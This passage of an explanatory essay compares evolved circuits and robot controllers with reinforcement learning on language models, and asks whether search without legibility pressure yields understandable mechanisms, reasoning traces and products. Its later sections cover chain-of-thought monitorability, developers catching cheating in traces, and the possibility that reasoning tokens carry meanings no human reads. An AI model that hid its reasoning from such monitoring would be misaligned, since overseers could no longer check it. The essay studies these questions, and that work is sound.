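# What Evolved Circuits and Programs Show About Optimization Without Legibility Pressure

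## The question and the two kinds of search

An evolutionary algorithm is a computer search that loosely imitates natural selection. It keeps a population of candidate designs, scores each on a task, and makes the next population from randomly changed copies of the better scorers. Since the 1990s, researchers have used such algorithms to produce electronic circuits, computer programs and robot controllers. In reinforcement learning, another family of search methods, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. AI companies use it to train language models on mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the final answer.

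In both cases people write down what counts as success and leave the means open. For circuits, Gordon and Bentley, in *On Evolvable Hardware*, recommend judging each candidate as a black box, by what it does rather than how it does it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, similarly write of neural networks that people "specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The question is what such a search produces when it rewards only performance. The answer is not obvious, because nothing pushes the search towards or away from designs that a person could follow, and a simple design might happen to be the easiest to find.

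*Legibility pressure* means any part of the reward, the search method or the building material that favours results people can understand. It can vary in strength, and it can be accidental. A scoring rule that deducts points for long programs applies some of this pressure, assuming short programs are easier to read. A construction kit that contains only well-behaved standard parts does too, even if whoever chose the kit was thinking about cost.

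It also matters which of three things people are supposed to understand. The *mechanism* is how a thing works inside, such as the currents in a circuit or the arithmetic in a neural network. The *trace* is the reasoning a system writes down before its answer, which for a language model is its chain of thought. The *product* is the finished output, such as a program or a proof. Any of these can be readable while the others are not. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how its author came upon it. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar distinction. It defines legibility as reasoning that is "clear and easy to check" and distinguishes it from explainability, which is about how the model actually reasoned, correctly or not.

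An evolved circuit produces no written trace, so the work on such circuits is mostly evidence about the mechanism. The argument about language models is mostly about the trace. For example, in a 2026 dispute on the forum LessWrong, in the comments on *The unintelligibility is ours*, commenters disagreed about which stages of training put pressure on the chain of thought. Applying a lesson from circuits to chains of thought therefore requires a reason to think that what holds for the mechanism also holds for the trace.

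### How engineers buy understanding

Human designers rarely end up with a machine that nobody can understand, because they keep it understandable as they design it. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson describes the conventional strategy in three steps. The designer first breaks the system into smaller parts that a person can understand one at a time, then restricts how the parts interact so that the interactions stay understandable. The designer repeats both steps level by level, which makes it possible to work with larger and larger units without thinking about what is inside them.

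The restrictions in the middle step are the main drawback. *Unconstrained Evolution and Hard Consequences* (Thompson, Harvey and Husbands, 1996) explains why designers cannot do without them. A designer works with an abstract model of the components and must keep anything the model omits from affecting the finished circuit. Otherwise the model's predictions will be wrong. Digital designers, for example, treat a transistor as a switch that is either on or off, but a real transistor passes through intermediate voltages as it switches. To keep the on-or-off model accurate, designers add a clock, a regular signal that paces the whole circuit, and let one part act on another only after the voltages have settled.

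These restrictions rule out much of what the hardware could do. Gordon and Bentley describe human design as a search within a reduced space that the designer has the skill to explore, and they count the components' unused behaviour as waste. But a person could hardly design without the restrictions. According to Thompson, they would have to consider, at every stage, the coupled differential equations for each piece of metal, oxide and silicon in the device. An evolutionary search makes a change, measures the result, and keeps or drops the change, so it needs neither those equations nor the simpler model.

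Modules may have uses besides helping the designer. Thompson and colleagues discuss the argument that evolution needs a kind of modularity, because if a small mutation disturbs everything, the search cannot improve one function without spoiling another. They are not sure that this implies modules in the physical layout, since the separable units could be pieces of behaviour spread over the whole circuit. They also expect symmetry and repetition to be useful in large designs, such as an artificial retina that needs the same local structure many times. So a tidy structure in an evolved artefact would not by itself prove that there was pressure for legibility.

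### One generation of an evolutionary search

Researchers usually evolve hardware with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm copies and alters each candidate's genotype, a string of bits, and tests its phenotype, the circuit that the string specifies.

The link between the two is easiest to see on a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose logic a user can rearrange by writing bits to its memory, whereas an ordinary chip keeps the circuit it was made with. Thompson used the Xilinx XC6216, which has a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Each cell can compute any logical function of two inputs, such as AND or OR. Electronic switches determine which neighbouring cells supply the inputs and what the cell passes on in each of four directions. The bits in memory set these switches, so changing the bits changes the physical circuit. No combination of bits can damage this chip, so a search can safely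 try any of them.

Thompson's own run, which sought a circuit to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, will serve as the example. He used a corner of 100 cells. With 18 bits to a cell, the genotype was a string of 1,800 bits, and the first population consisted of fifty random strings. A generation then went like this:

1. The computer wrote one string to the chip, played ten half-second tones to the resulting circuit in random order, and measured the output voltage. The fitness, meaning the score, was the gap between the average output for one tone and the average output for the other.
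2. After doing this for all fifty strings, it ranked them and copied the best one into the next generation unchanged.
3. It picked parents for the other 49 places by a lottery that favoured high ranks. The top string could expect twice as many offspring as the one in the middle.
4. With probability 0.7 it applied crossover: it cut two parent strings at the same random point and joined the front of one to the back of the other.
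5. It applied mutation, flipping each bit with a small probability, so that a string changed in 2.7 places on average.

The fifty new strings then went back to step 1. Each test took five seconds, so a generation took a little over four minutes, and Thompson ran the process for 5,000 generations, or two to three weeks. Thompson and colleagues point out that ranking the candidates keeps the strength of selection constant, whether the best one is far ahead of the others or only just ahead.

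None of the five steps refers to the structure of the circuit. The score measures only how far apart each candidate's two outputs are. Anyone can inspect all 1,800 bits of the genotype and still have no idea how the circuit works, so access to every detail of a design doesn't make its mechanism readable.

Thompson tested every candidate on the physical chip, an approach called intrinsic evolution. The search could therefore use anything the silicon did, including effects that the manufacturer regarded as irrelevant. The alternative is to test candidates in a simulator, which limits the search to the behavior a programmer put into it. If the simulator models ideal logic gates, a digital engineer could at least draw every high-scoring design as a logic diagram. A more faithful simulator is not always an option because, according to Thompson and colleagues, simulating hardware physics in detail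 often takes too much computation for the many trials that evolution needs.

Genetic programming runs the same loop on software. *A Genetic Programming Tutorial* describes it as an extension of the genetic algorithm in which the population consists of programs, usually represented as trees, instead of fixed-length strings. In the tree for (x + 2) × y, the multiplication is at the top, with y on one branch and the addition of x and 2 on the other. Crossover cuts a branch from one tree and attaches it to another, and mutation replaces a branch with a random new one. Trees can therefore grow, unlike Thompson's strings. An evolved program also consists of symbols that programmers already know, and anyone who can follow the code understands how the program works.

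### One step of reinforcement learning on a language model

A language model is a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers first pretrain it by adjusting the weights until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Training with rewards therefore starts from a model that already writes something close to ordinary language, not from random strings.

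The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such training run in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simpler of its two models, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. At each step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, drawing tokens at random according to its own probabilities. Each answer consisted of a chain of thought and a final result. A rule-based checker compared the result with the known solution or ran the submitted code on test cases. The model earned rewards for correct results and for placing its reasoning between the prescribed markers, but not for the content of that reasoning.

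The next stage turns rewards into changes of the weights, by the method called policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the model in training). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, reduces it to a product of two factors. With the whole answer counted as one action, it reads:

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; A \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here x is the question, y is one of the sampled answers, θ stands for all the weights, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the weights so that y becomes more likely. The number A, the advantage, measures how much better the answer did than average. If A is positive, the weights move in that direction, and if it is negative they move the opposite way. DeepSeek computed it within each group of sixteen answers:

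$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_{16})}$$

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0, and four of the sixteen answers are correct. The mean is 0.25, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all sixteen are correct, every advantage is zero and the question has no effect on the weights. DeepSeek's version also limits how far a single step can shift the probabilities.

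The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each token. Lambert notes that in methods of this type, every token in the answer has the same advantage. The update makes the whole text of a successful answer more likely, including any steps that contributed nothing.

Developers can add a KL penalty to keep a model close to its earlier way of writing. They keep a frozen copy of an earlier version of the model and subtract from the objective a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ. This works if the penalty's coefficient is large enough. DeepSeek set it to 0.001 and replaced the frozen copy with the latest model every 400 steps. According to Lambert, many training runs for reasoning models omit the penalty.

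The two loops vary different things. Thompson's algorithm altered whole circuits and copied the good ones. In the language model's loop, the candidates are pieces of text, and training changes the one network that wrote them. The network's weights are judged only by the text it writes.

### Where legibility pressure can enter

In an evolutionary search, pressure toward legibility can enter most obviously through the fitness function, for instance as a deduction for size. It can also enter through the encoding. Thompson remarks that his genotype had no bias in favour of modules, but an encoding could easily have one if it let a string define a block once and use it several times. The material can also add pressure, since a compulsory clock or a simulator of ideal gates excludes whole classes of designs that engineers would find hard to analyse. Some of this pressure is a by-product of other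 aims. Gordon and Bentley mention pattern-recognition circuits whose makers built in a preference for short descriptions so that the circuits would cope well with new inputs.

Reinforcement learning offers similar openings, and they differ in what they make readable. For its second model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the intended language, which is direct pressure on the trace. Kirchner and colleagues put pressure on the written solution. In their set-up a smaller model, the verifier, estimates whether a solution is right, and the larger model earns more when the verifier finds its correct solutions convincing. Their formal conditions on the reward rank any correct solution above any incorrect one, so the larger model cannot make up for a wrong answer by sounding persuasive. (Since the solution is itself a worked chain of thought,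 trace and product coincide in this case.)

The largest source of pressure toward readable reasoning may lie outside the reward. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, observe that nearly all the training pressure on earlier language models came from text that humans had written or rated. Reinforcement learning on outcomes doesn't use such text, but it starts from a model trained on it. DeepSeek reinforced this influence in R1 by training it on several thousand examples of conversational, human-like reasoning before reinforcement learning began. The transformer, the standard design for language models, also has to pass any long enough chain of successive reasoning steps through the written text, because it has no other place to carry intermediate results forward. Hard problems therefore require a written trace, but the trace need not be readable, since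 the tokens could in principle carry meanings that no human knows. Korbak and colleagues instead base their expectation of readable text on the habits that pretraining leaves behind.

Korbak and colleagues also list indirect ways that training can affect the chain of thought. Rewarding final answers that please a reader can change the chain of thought too, because the same weights produce both. Developers who read the traces, notice cheating and repair the training tasks are selecting among whole training runs, which Korbak and colleagues call an evolutionary pressure.

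Acting directly on the mechanism requires constraining the network itself, which none of these measures does. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They pretrained small models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was left, so each neuron had only a few connections. This applies the middle step of Thompson's design strategy, restricting how the parts interact, to a neural network.

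Readability can also be added after the search is over. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a separate translator model that rewrites a finished solver's solutions in a form that is easier to check, without changing the solver. A readable result may therefore be clear only because of the translator, in which case its readability is not evidence of what the original search tends to produce.

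## Evolved circuits taken apart in the laboratory

Researchers have studied the circuit from Thompson's run, which distinguishes a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz one, more than most products of artificial evolution. Thompson examined it in the laboratory as soon as it worked, and he and a colleague later analyzed it in much more depth. The circuit is partly understood, although popular accounts have made it famous as one that nobody understands.

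### A slow task for fast parts

The task would be easy with ordinary components. A designer could count clock ticks between one rise of the input and the next, or time the wave with a resistor and a capacitor. Thompson supplied no clock and no parts outside the chip. Each cell passes on a signal within a few nanoseconds, while the two tones repeat every 1 and every 0.1 milliseconds, around five orders of magnitude slower. The search had to connect a hundred of these fast cells into a circuit that worked on the much slower timescale of the tones, which many people thought impossible.

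An electronic integrator measured the outputs for the score: during each test tone t, it summed the voltage into a reading i_t. If S₁ stands for the five 1 kHz tones and S₁₀ for the five 10 kHz tones, then, apart from a constant factor,

$$\text{fitness} \;\propto\; \left|\, k_1 \sum_{t \in S_1} i_t \;-\; k_2 \sum_{t \in S_{10}} i_t \,\right|$$

with k₁ = 1/30730.746 and k₂ = 1/30527.973. The two constants differ by only 0.7 per cent, but the search depended on them. The integrator's reading of a square wave varied slightly with the frequency, so a circuit that merely passed its input straight to its output earned a small positive score. With both constants set to 1, this useless wire was a trap that the search could not get out of. Thompson therefore measured the effect and chose constants that gave the wire a score of zero. He had also tried a cruder score, which registered only whether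 the output was above or below the threshold between logical 0 and 1. Those runs failed, and he concluded that the score has to register very small improvements.

Because the formula takes the absolute value of the difference, the circuit could output the high voltage for either tone and the low voltage for the other. Thompson left this open on purpose, since a search finds a solution more easily when more solutions exist.

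An oscilloscope, which draws a voltage against time, showed him the output of the best circuit throughout the run.

| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 V | constant 5 V |
| 220 | copy of the input, with a fast ripple on the high part | the same |
| 650 | high, with occasional drops | copy of the input |
| 1,100 | almost steadily high | not steady |
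| 1,400 | mostly high, in odd waveforms | mostly low, in odd waveforms |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | steady low | steady high, with rare spikes |
| 4,100 | steady low | steady high |

The circuits improved unevenly. By generation 1,100 the output for the 1 kHz tone was nearly perfect, but by generation 1,400 that behaviour had disappeared. Sometime before generation 2,800 the high and low outputs swapped. Thompson wrote that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". The ripple at generation 220 was already faster than the chip can make logical transitions.

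His explanation is that a logic gate is physically a few transistors with very high amplification, and nothing in the test required the gates inside the circuit to settle at 0 or 1. The final output is digital because the score was highest when its voltage was at either extreme.

### Finding the cells that matter

To find which cells contributed to the circuit's performance, Thompson first traced every path through the wires and cells that led to the output and discarded the rest, which left about half the cells and wires. He then looked for the largest set of cells whose outputs he could clamp, or hold at a constant 0 or 1, without harming performance. A program picked a cell at random, clamped it to a random value, ran a longer test than the search had used, and released the cell if the score fell.

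The program was unreliable in the top left corner. Clamping any one cell there did too little harm for the test to detect, but the losses added up, and the damage was obvious by the time the program had clamped them all. Thompson finished testing these cells by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes to catch rare spikes.

The functional circuit had 32 cells. Thompson shaded a few of them grey in his drawing because they had no connected path to the output, yet clamping them made the circuit perform worse. Most of the grey cells had a small influence. Clamping one in the top left corner, for example, added stray pulses or slightly delayed the change from one answer to the other. A single grey cell at the bottom right had a large influence, even though nothing used its own result. Two working connections did pass through that cell to other places. Thompson suspected a very local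 effect between neighbouring cells, perhaps through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling.

He also suggested why the working core was so small. In a search of this kind, populations can drift towards designs that most mutations leave unharmed, and a circuit with fewer working cells gives a mutation fewer places to do damage. If he was right, the search method favoured small circuits even though the score didn't measure size. Despite its small size, the core wasn't readable, because feedback paths ran all through it.

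The circuit also responded consistently to tones that had not been used in testing. Its output was a steady 5 V for every frequency above about 4.5 kHz and a steady 0 V for every frequency below about 1.6 kHz, with pulses in between. Temperature shifted this range. Thompson heated the chip with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it by opening the laboratory windows on a breezy evening. At 43.0 °C the output for the 10 kHz tone began to drop out briefly, and at 23.5 °C the output for the 1 kHz tone began to jump to 5 V. The circuit worked perfectly across the range of about ten degrees that the laboratory had gone through during the run. Thompson thought it unreasonable to expect more, because the circuit had no clock and relied on the timing of its components, which changes with temperature.

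He then loaded the final population into a different 10 by 10 region of the same chip. The best circuit lost about 7 per cent of its score, but another member of the population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect, and after 100 more generations the population was performing perfectly again. When he moved this new population back to the original region, its best member lost some of its score, but another member worked perfectly. The best circuits therefore depended on the region where they had evolved, but the population could adapt to a new region with little further evolution. This encouraged him to plan a search that would score each circuit on several chips at different temperatures.

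### The second analysis

Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell reported a second analysis in 1999. They aimed for a partial explanation. An engineer who wanted to use such a circuit would first ask whether it would keep working, because each test had lasted only seconds, and even a simple system with feedback can behave well for a long time and then change abruptly. People usually explain a designed machine by saying what each part does, but the parts of an evolved one may not have separate jobs. Thompson and Layzell did not assume that they would, and expected some of the work to resemble neuroscience more than electronics.

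They reasoned that watching a circuit perform its task reveals little about the mechanism, because the visible behaviour mostly reflects the specification it meets. An analyst has to measure inside the circuit or disturb it. Their tactics included changing the input, temperature or supply voltage, replacing parts, and applying standard electronic theory to the parts it could explain. An analyst can also simulate the circuit, rebuild it from different components, record its power consumption, or pick up its radio emissions. Two further tactics work only for evolved circuits. An analyst can study earlier generations, which may show the mechanism in a cruder and plainer form, or look in the final population for slightly different relatives that work by the same principle.

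They first treated every cell as if it were an ordinary logic gate, which let them draw the circuit as a logic diagram. The diagram had three parts, A, B and C, with several feedback loops. No clock controlled these loops, but many gates had outputs that a single input could determine. For example, an AND gate with one input at 0 outputs 0 whatever its other input is. Whenever the circuit's input was high, a cascade of such gates cut every loop in parts A and B, and all the gates there settled at fixed values within 20 nanoseconds.

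Part C worked as a kind of memory for the answer. Its centre was a multiplexer, a switch that passes on one of two signals. While part B was at rest, the multiplexer passed on its own output from about 9 nanoseconds earlier, and such a loop is most stable when it holds its value. The whole circuit's output came from this loop.

Thompson and Layzell next fed in single pulses instead of tones. The output changed only when the input fell from high to low, and its new value depended on how long the input had been high. The length of the low stretches made no difference, as long as the input was low for at least 200 nanoseconds before and after the pulse. So the circuit measured pulse width (500 microseconds for the 1 kHz tone and 50 for the 10 kHz tone) rather than frequency. The correct output appeared within 200 nanoseconds of the end of a single pulse.

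This was very strange because, by their own analysis, parts A and B stopped changing within the first 20 nanoseconds of the pulse and part C did not change at all. Yet the pulse lasted thousands of times longer than that, and its length affected what happened afterwards.

The researchers tried hard to disprove their own conclusion. The circuit's power consumption fell to its resting level during the pulse. They also routed internal signals, one at a time, to an external pin. This sometimes altered or destroyed the circuit's behaviour, but they observed at least one signal from every feedback loop while the circuit still worked, and saw no activity. Pulses too short to reach the pin might still have been circulating, so they designed a detector for them using two of the chip's cells. It detected nothing in any loop.

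The researchers simulated the circuit over a wide range of delays and stray capacitances. The simulation confirmed that everything settled within a few tens of nanoseconds, but it did not help with the central puzzle because the simulated circuit never distinguished the pulses. They then built the circuit from separate multiplexer chips, imitating the way the FPGA makes its gates and the relative delays between them, but this version also failed to do so.

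They also examined the first circuit in the run that had responded to frequency. After a pulse, its output oscillated at one of two frequencies, depending on how long the pulse had been. Its immediate predecessor had always oscillated at the lower of the two. The differences between the two circuits were tiny, such as which neighbour supplied an input that a cell's function ignored, and their logic diagrams were identical. The mutation had introduced the ability that the search went on to refine, but a reader of the diagrams would have concluded that it changed nothing.

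Part A of the final circuit still had the two kinds of oscillation. When the input falls, part A is free to oscillate again, and how it starts depends on the length of the pulse. Parts B and C turn the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds or so into a steady high or low output. Thompson and Layzell understood this stage in detail and reproduced it in simulation. The stage depended on the exact delays of the connections from A to B and C. That dependence also explained the grey cells, which all lie on or beside those connections. Changing the delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the grey cells.

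They did not find out what physically carries the information about the pulse's length. Something sets part A's starting condition while the circuit is static, and it is specific to this kind of chip, since neither the simulation nor the rebuilt circuit showed it. The measurements ruled out hidden circuit activity, slow beats between fast oscillations, and the chip heating itself. They tentatively guessed that a stray capacitance slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, also describe it as a subtle analogue property, "possibly parasitic capacitance".

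The circuit is very unlikely to break down suddenly after working well for a long time, because each high half of the input wave resets the entire circuit to the same logical state, so problems cannot build up over many cycles. This conclusion could be reached even though the timing mechanism was unknown.

### What the retellings get wrong

*Creatures from primordial silicon* (Davidson, 1997), a New Scientist article published before the second analysis, quoted Thompson as not having "the faintest idea how it works". In the article, Thompson guessed that the feedback loops made delayed copies of the signal, which then interfered with the original. The later finding that the loops are static during the pulse rules this out. *On the Origin of Circuits* (Damn Interesting, 2007) told the story to a wide audience without the second analysis, and presented the circuit as one that had baffled Thompson.

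Popular accounts also get several details wrong. Damn Interesting counts 37 working cells, probably because Davidson gives 32 essential cells and "a further five" without connections, but Thompson's 32 appears to include the grey cells already. Both articles say the circuit failed when the unconnected cells were disabled, and Damn Interesting says that disabling any one of them was enough. Thompson saw severe damage from one cell and minor faults from the others. Damn Interesting also names magnetic fields as the likely link between those cells and the rest. Thompson had listed electromagnetic coupling as one possibility, but the second analysis established that the cells affected the delays of neighbouring connections. Finally, Damn Interesting describes the corner of a hundred cells as the whole chip.

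Specialists have exaggerated too. Layzell (1998), in *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'*, wrote that the circuit failed when moved to another area of the same chip, but Thompson had measured a loss of 7 per cent there. Layzell and Thompson later found that the circuit performed worse on a different chip of the same type, but they did not call this a complete failure. The claim in Davidson that a human designer would have needed more than ten times as many components goes further than Thompson's own paper, which says only that a human design would probably take significantly more silicon, and that a "genius" might prove otherwise. Nobody in these accounts had given a human designer the same problem under the same rules.

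With these corrections, the circuit is less mysterious than its reputation suggests. Its one remaining oddity is that its timing relies on something the normal description of the chip leaves out.

### A NOT gate, some oscillators and a radio

Evolved circuits are difficult to analyze on an FPGA because the interesting signals are inside the chip. Layzell therefore built a circuit board with connections that test equipment could reach. The genotype set about 1,500 electronic switches, which could connect transistors and other parts on plug-in boards in roughly 10⁴²⁰ ways.

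He started with a NOT gate, whose output should be high when its input is low, and vice versa. In one experiment he put a poor gate of his own design in an otherwise random population. Over 470 generations the best score rose from 32,000 to 97,000, out of a possible 140,000. The improved gate used the same single transistor. Each closed switch acts as a small resistor, and the search had connected the transistor to the 0 V line through all the spare paths in parallel, which lowers the combined resistance. Nobody had supplied this trick, but an engineer can explain it with the elementary rules for resistors.

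A second gate, evolved without a human design to start from, worked almost perfectly after about 2,100 generations, even though it lacked a connection to the 0 V line that it appeared to need. Layzell found that the oscilloscope he was using to watch the output provided the connection, because its resistance of ten million ohms let a little current through to ground. When he unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. Bird and Layzell report that a simulation with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope worked, which strongly supports this explanation. One of the gate's two transistors could be unplugged with no apparent effect. Replacing the transistors with others of the same type hardly changed the score, so the gate depended on the oscilloscope but not on the quirks of particular transistors.

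Layzell then gave the search ten transistors for the same simple job. The best circuit used eight of them, with many feedback loops. It performed no better than the smaller gate and failed if any one of the eight was missing. But whichever transistor he removed, at least one of the fifty circuits in the population still scored over 75 per cent of the maximum. He suggested this tolerance as one possible reason the best circuit was so elaborate.

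The oscillators were a harder task. An oscillator produces a regular wave, and designers usually set its frequency with a capacitor and a resistor. Layzell wanted one at 25 kHz made from ten transistors and no capacitors. A random network of transistors almost never oscillates, so a score that rewarded only frequency and regularity would have given the search nothing to start from. As Bird and Layzell report, he added a reward for any output signal, even noise:

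$$\text{fitness} = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz} \\[2mm] a & \text{if } f \le 60\ \text{Hz} \end{cases}$$

Here a is the strength of the output, f is its average frequency over twenty samples, k is a constant, and f_min and f_max are the lowest and highest frequencies among those samples. The ratio f_min/f_max is 1 for a perfectly steady wave and smaller for an unsteady one. The 60 Hz limit prevented circuits from scoring for the 50 Hz hum of the British mains.

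Ten of the twenty runs succeeded, producing oscillators within 1 per cent of the target frequency. Nobody has fully explained how these oscillators work. Swapping the transistors for nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30 per cent. A simulation that included all the stray capacitance the experimenters expected did not oscillate. They believe that the board's switches play an important part. Layzell had built the board to make analysis easier, but the switches are themselves chips, and a probe can reach only their outer connections.

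Some high-scoring circuits amplified radio waves from computers in the laboratory instead of oscillating. Their output was weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and its frequency wandered, but the radio waves happened to be steady enough during the two milliseconds of a test. The copper tracks of the circuit board served as an aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a very faint signal registered. Many of the circuits that failed to oscillate showed the same sensitivity when someone held a hand near them, which raised their output voltage.

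This radio is a clear case of reward hacking. The term a, which Layzell had added to get the search started, rewarded amplification of any kind, and a circuit that amplified a steady outside signal then scored points for frequency as well. Someone had to look at the output on an oscilloscope to discover this, because the score alone did not reveal it.

Some of the evolved oscillators stopped working when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench, apparently because of a tiny disturbance in the supply voltage. After being reloaded onto the board, the circuit worked whether the iron was on or off, but not if the switches closed in a different order from the original one. Bird and Layzell suspect that a particular order left behind a charge that started the oscillation. If so, a diagram of the finished connections could not show why the circuit ran, because that depended partly on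 how it had been set up.

Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because nobody would have thought to include radio waves from nearby computers. They identify only one earlier device that built its own sensors in a comparable way. In 1958 the cyberneticist Gordon Pask put electrodes into a solution of iron salts, where iron threads grew along the paths of the current, and rewarded useful behaviour with more current. In about half a day he could train the threads to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz tone. Bird and Layzell accept that constraints would make evolved circuits more transparent, but object that the same constraints would remove any benefit of unconventional designs, including new sensors.

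### Repetitions on current chips

Work of this kind on FPGAs nearly stopped when Xilinx discontinued the chip Thompson had used. That chip's configuration bits were openly documented, but manufacturers of later chips kept theirs secret, so outside researchers could not safely let a search change them. That changed after engineers worked out the configuration format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40, and published it in 2015.

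Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, evolved circuits without a clock on 96 blocks of this chip. Each block has 864 configuration bits, far too many to search at 3.5 seconds per test, so they allowed only connections between neighbouring blocks, at most two inputs per block, and one logic function in each. One task was to evolve an oscillator, with fitness 1/|f − n|, where f is the number of pulses wanted in a second and n the number counted. The best circuit reached the maximum score after about 75 generations, but its voltage stayed high and dipped at irregular intervals, and in later measurements the count missed the target by up to 100 Hz. Fitness depended only on the number of pulses in a second, so the circuit could reach the maximum score without spacing them evenly.

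Whitley and colleagues loaded this circuit onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third oscillated at around 30 kHz, a completely different frequency. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output faded out, and the output recovered when the chip cooled. After being refrigerated at 7 °C, the chip gave no output for several minutes, until it had warmed up.

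For comparison, they had earlier run a simple oscillator of their own design, a chain through all the blocks, on four chips. Like the evolved oscillator, it had no clock. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz across the chips, a spread of about 6 per cent, so a circuit without a clock varies from chip to chip but need not fail. The evolved oscillator depended far more on the chip it had evolved on. However, it was only one circuit and was unsteady even on that chip, so this is weak evidence about evolved oscillators in general.

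*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) describes a replication of Thompson's tone discriminator experiment. It reproduced the structure of the old chip on an iCE40 and evolved a circuit that can tell the tones apart. The set-up can try over 130 times as many configurations per second as earlier ones. The result shows that Thompson's success did not depend on one discontinued chip. Someone would have to take the new circuit apart to learn whether it keeps time in the same way as the old one. Whitley's doctoral dissertation at Indiana University, *The Intrinsic Evolution of Reconfigurable Electronic Circuitry* (2024), is a later work on the field.

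### How common such circuits are

One well-dissected circuit proves that a search rewarding only the output can produce a working circuit whose logic diagram omits the thing that makes it work. Ordinary methods of analysis still explained most, but not all, of how the circuit works.

Thompson and Layzell's study can't show how often this happens, because they chose a circuit they thought was probably the strangest unconstrained evolved circuit yet reported. The less famous circuits from the same laboratory vary. An engineer can explain one gate with resistors, another gate needed an oscilloscope but worked with any transistors of the right type, and some oscillators still lack an explanation.

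Other groups have run the tone task more than once, and some of their runs failed. Langeheine, Trefzer and colleagues, in *On the Evolution of Analog Electronic Circuits Using Building Blocks*, used a chip of 256 programmable transistors and tones of 40 and 200 kHz. Between tests they loaded a random configuration so that no candidate could benefit from charge left by the previous one. Many runs that started from single transistors got stuck at a constant output halfway between high and low, which is the best score available to a circuit that does not tell the tones apart. Some winning circuits scored below that level when Langeheine and colleagues retested them a hundred times. Runs that could use ready-made logic gates reached moderate quality more often, but the best circuits of both kinds were about equally good, and neither kind matched Thompson's. *Evolution in Materio* describes a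 tone discriminator evolved in liquid crystal for 100 Hz and 5 kHz, where some attempts also failed.

These rates measure success at the task, not how often the mechanisms are unreadable. Measuring that would require taking apart every successful circuit from many runs, including the uninteresting ones. To take apart a single circuit, Thompson and Layzell used a logic diagram, probes inside the chip, a purpose-built pulse detector, a simulation, a second version made of separate chips, and a search back through the circuit's ancestors.

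## Evolved robot and agent controllers taken apart

A robot's movements change what its sensors pick up next, so part of the cause of its behaviour lies outside its controller. This makes the controller harder to explain than a tone discriminator, whose output does not affect the tones it receives. But controllers can also be easier to explain, because many run in simulation, where an analyst can read every internal value at every moment. *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control* (Husbands, Harvey and Cliff, 1993), an early analysis of evolved controllers, examined neural networks evolved to control a robot.

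### A controller with 32 bits of memory

In 1995 Thompson reported the first evolved hardware controller for a real robot. The two-wheeled robot was 46 cm across and had to keep away from the walls of an empty 2.9 by 4.2 metre arena. Its only sensors were two sonars, one pointing left and one right, which fired five times a second. Each sonar held its output at 1 from when it fired until the first echo came back, so a longer pulse meant a more distant wall.

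Thompson and colleagues describe how a conventional designer would handle these pulses. Timers would turn their lengths into numbers, a central controller would compute a speed for each wheel, and further circuits would turn the speeds into pulses for the motors, all in step with a clock. Thompson instead wired the sonars directly to a memory chip and the chip's outputs directly to the motors. The memory served as a look-up table. Two signals from the sonars and two fed back from the chip's own outputs selected one of 16 entries, and each entry held the next two output bits, making 32 bits in all. The search set these bits, the clock speed, and whether each signal waited for the clock or passed straight through.

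The score for a trial of T seconds was

$$\text{fitness} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (G_x + G_y - s)\,dt, \qquad G_j = \exp(-k_j d_j^2) \ \text{ for } j = x, y$$

where d_x and d_y are the robot's distances from the centre of the room in the two directions, and s is 1 while the robot stands still and 0 otherwise. The constants k_x and k_y make each G fall from 1 at the centre to 0.1 at a wall. Every candidate had four trials, and only the worst one counted. During evolution the wheels spun in the air while a computer worked out where the robot would have gone and generated the matching echoes. After 35 generations the robot avoided walls very well, both in this virtual arena and in the real one.

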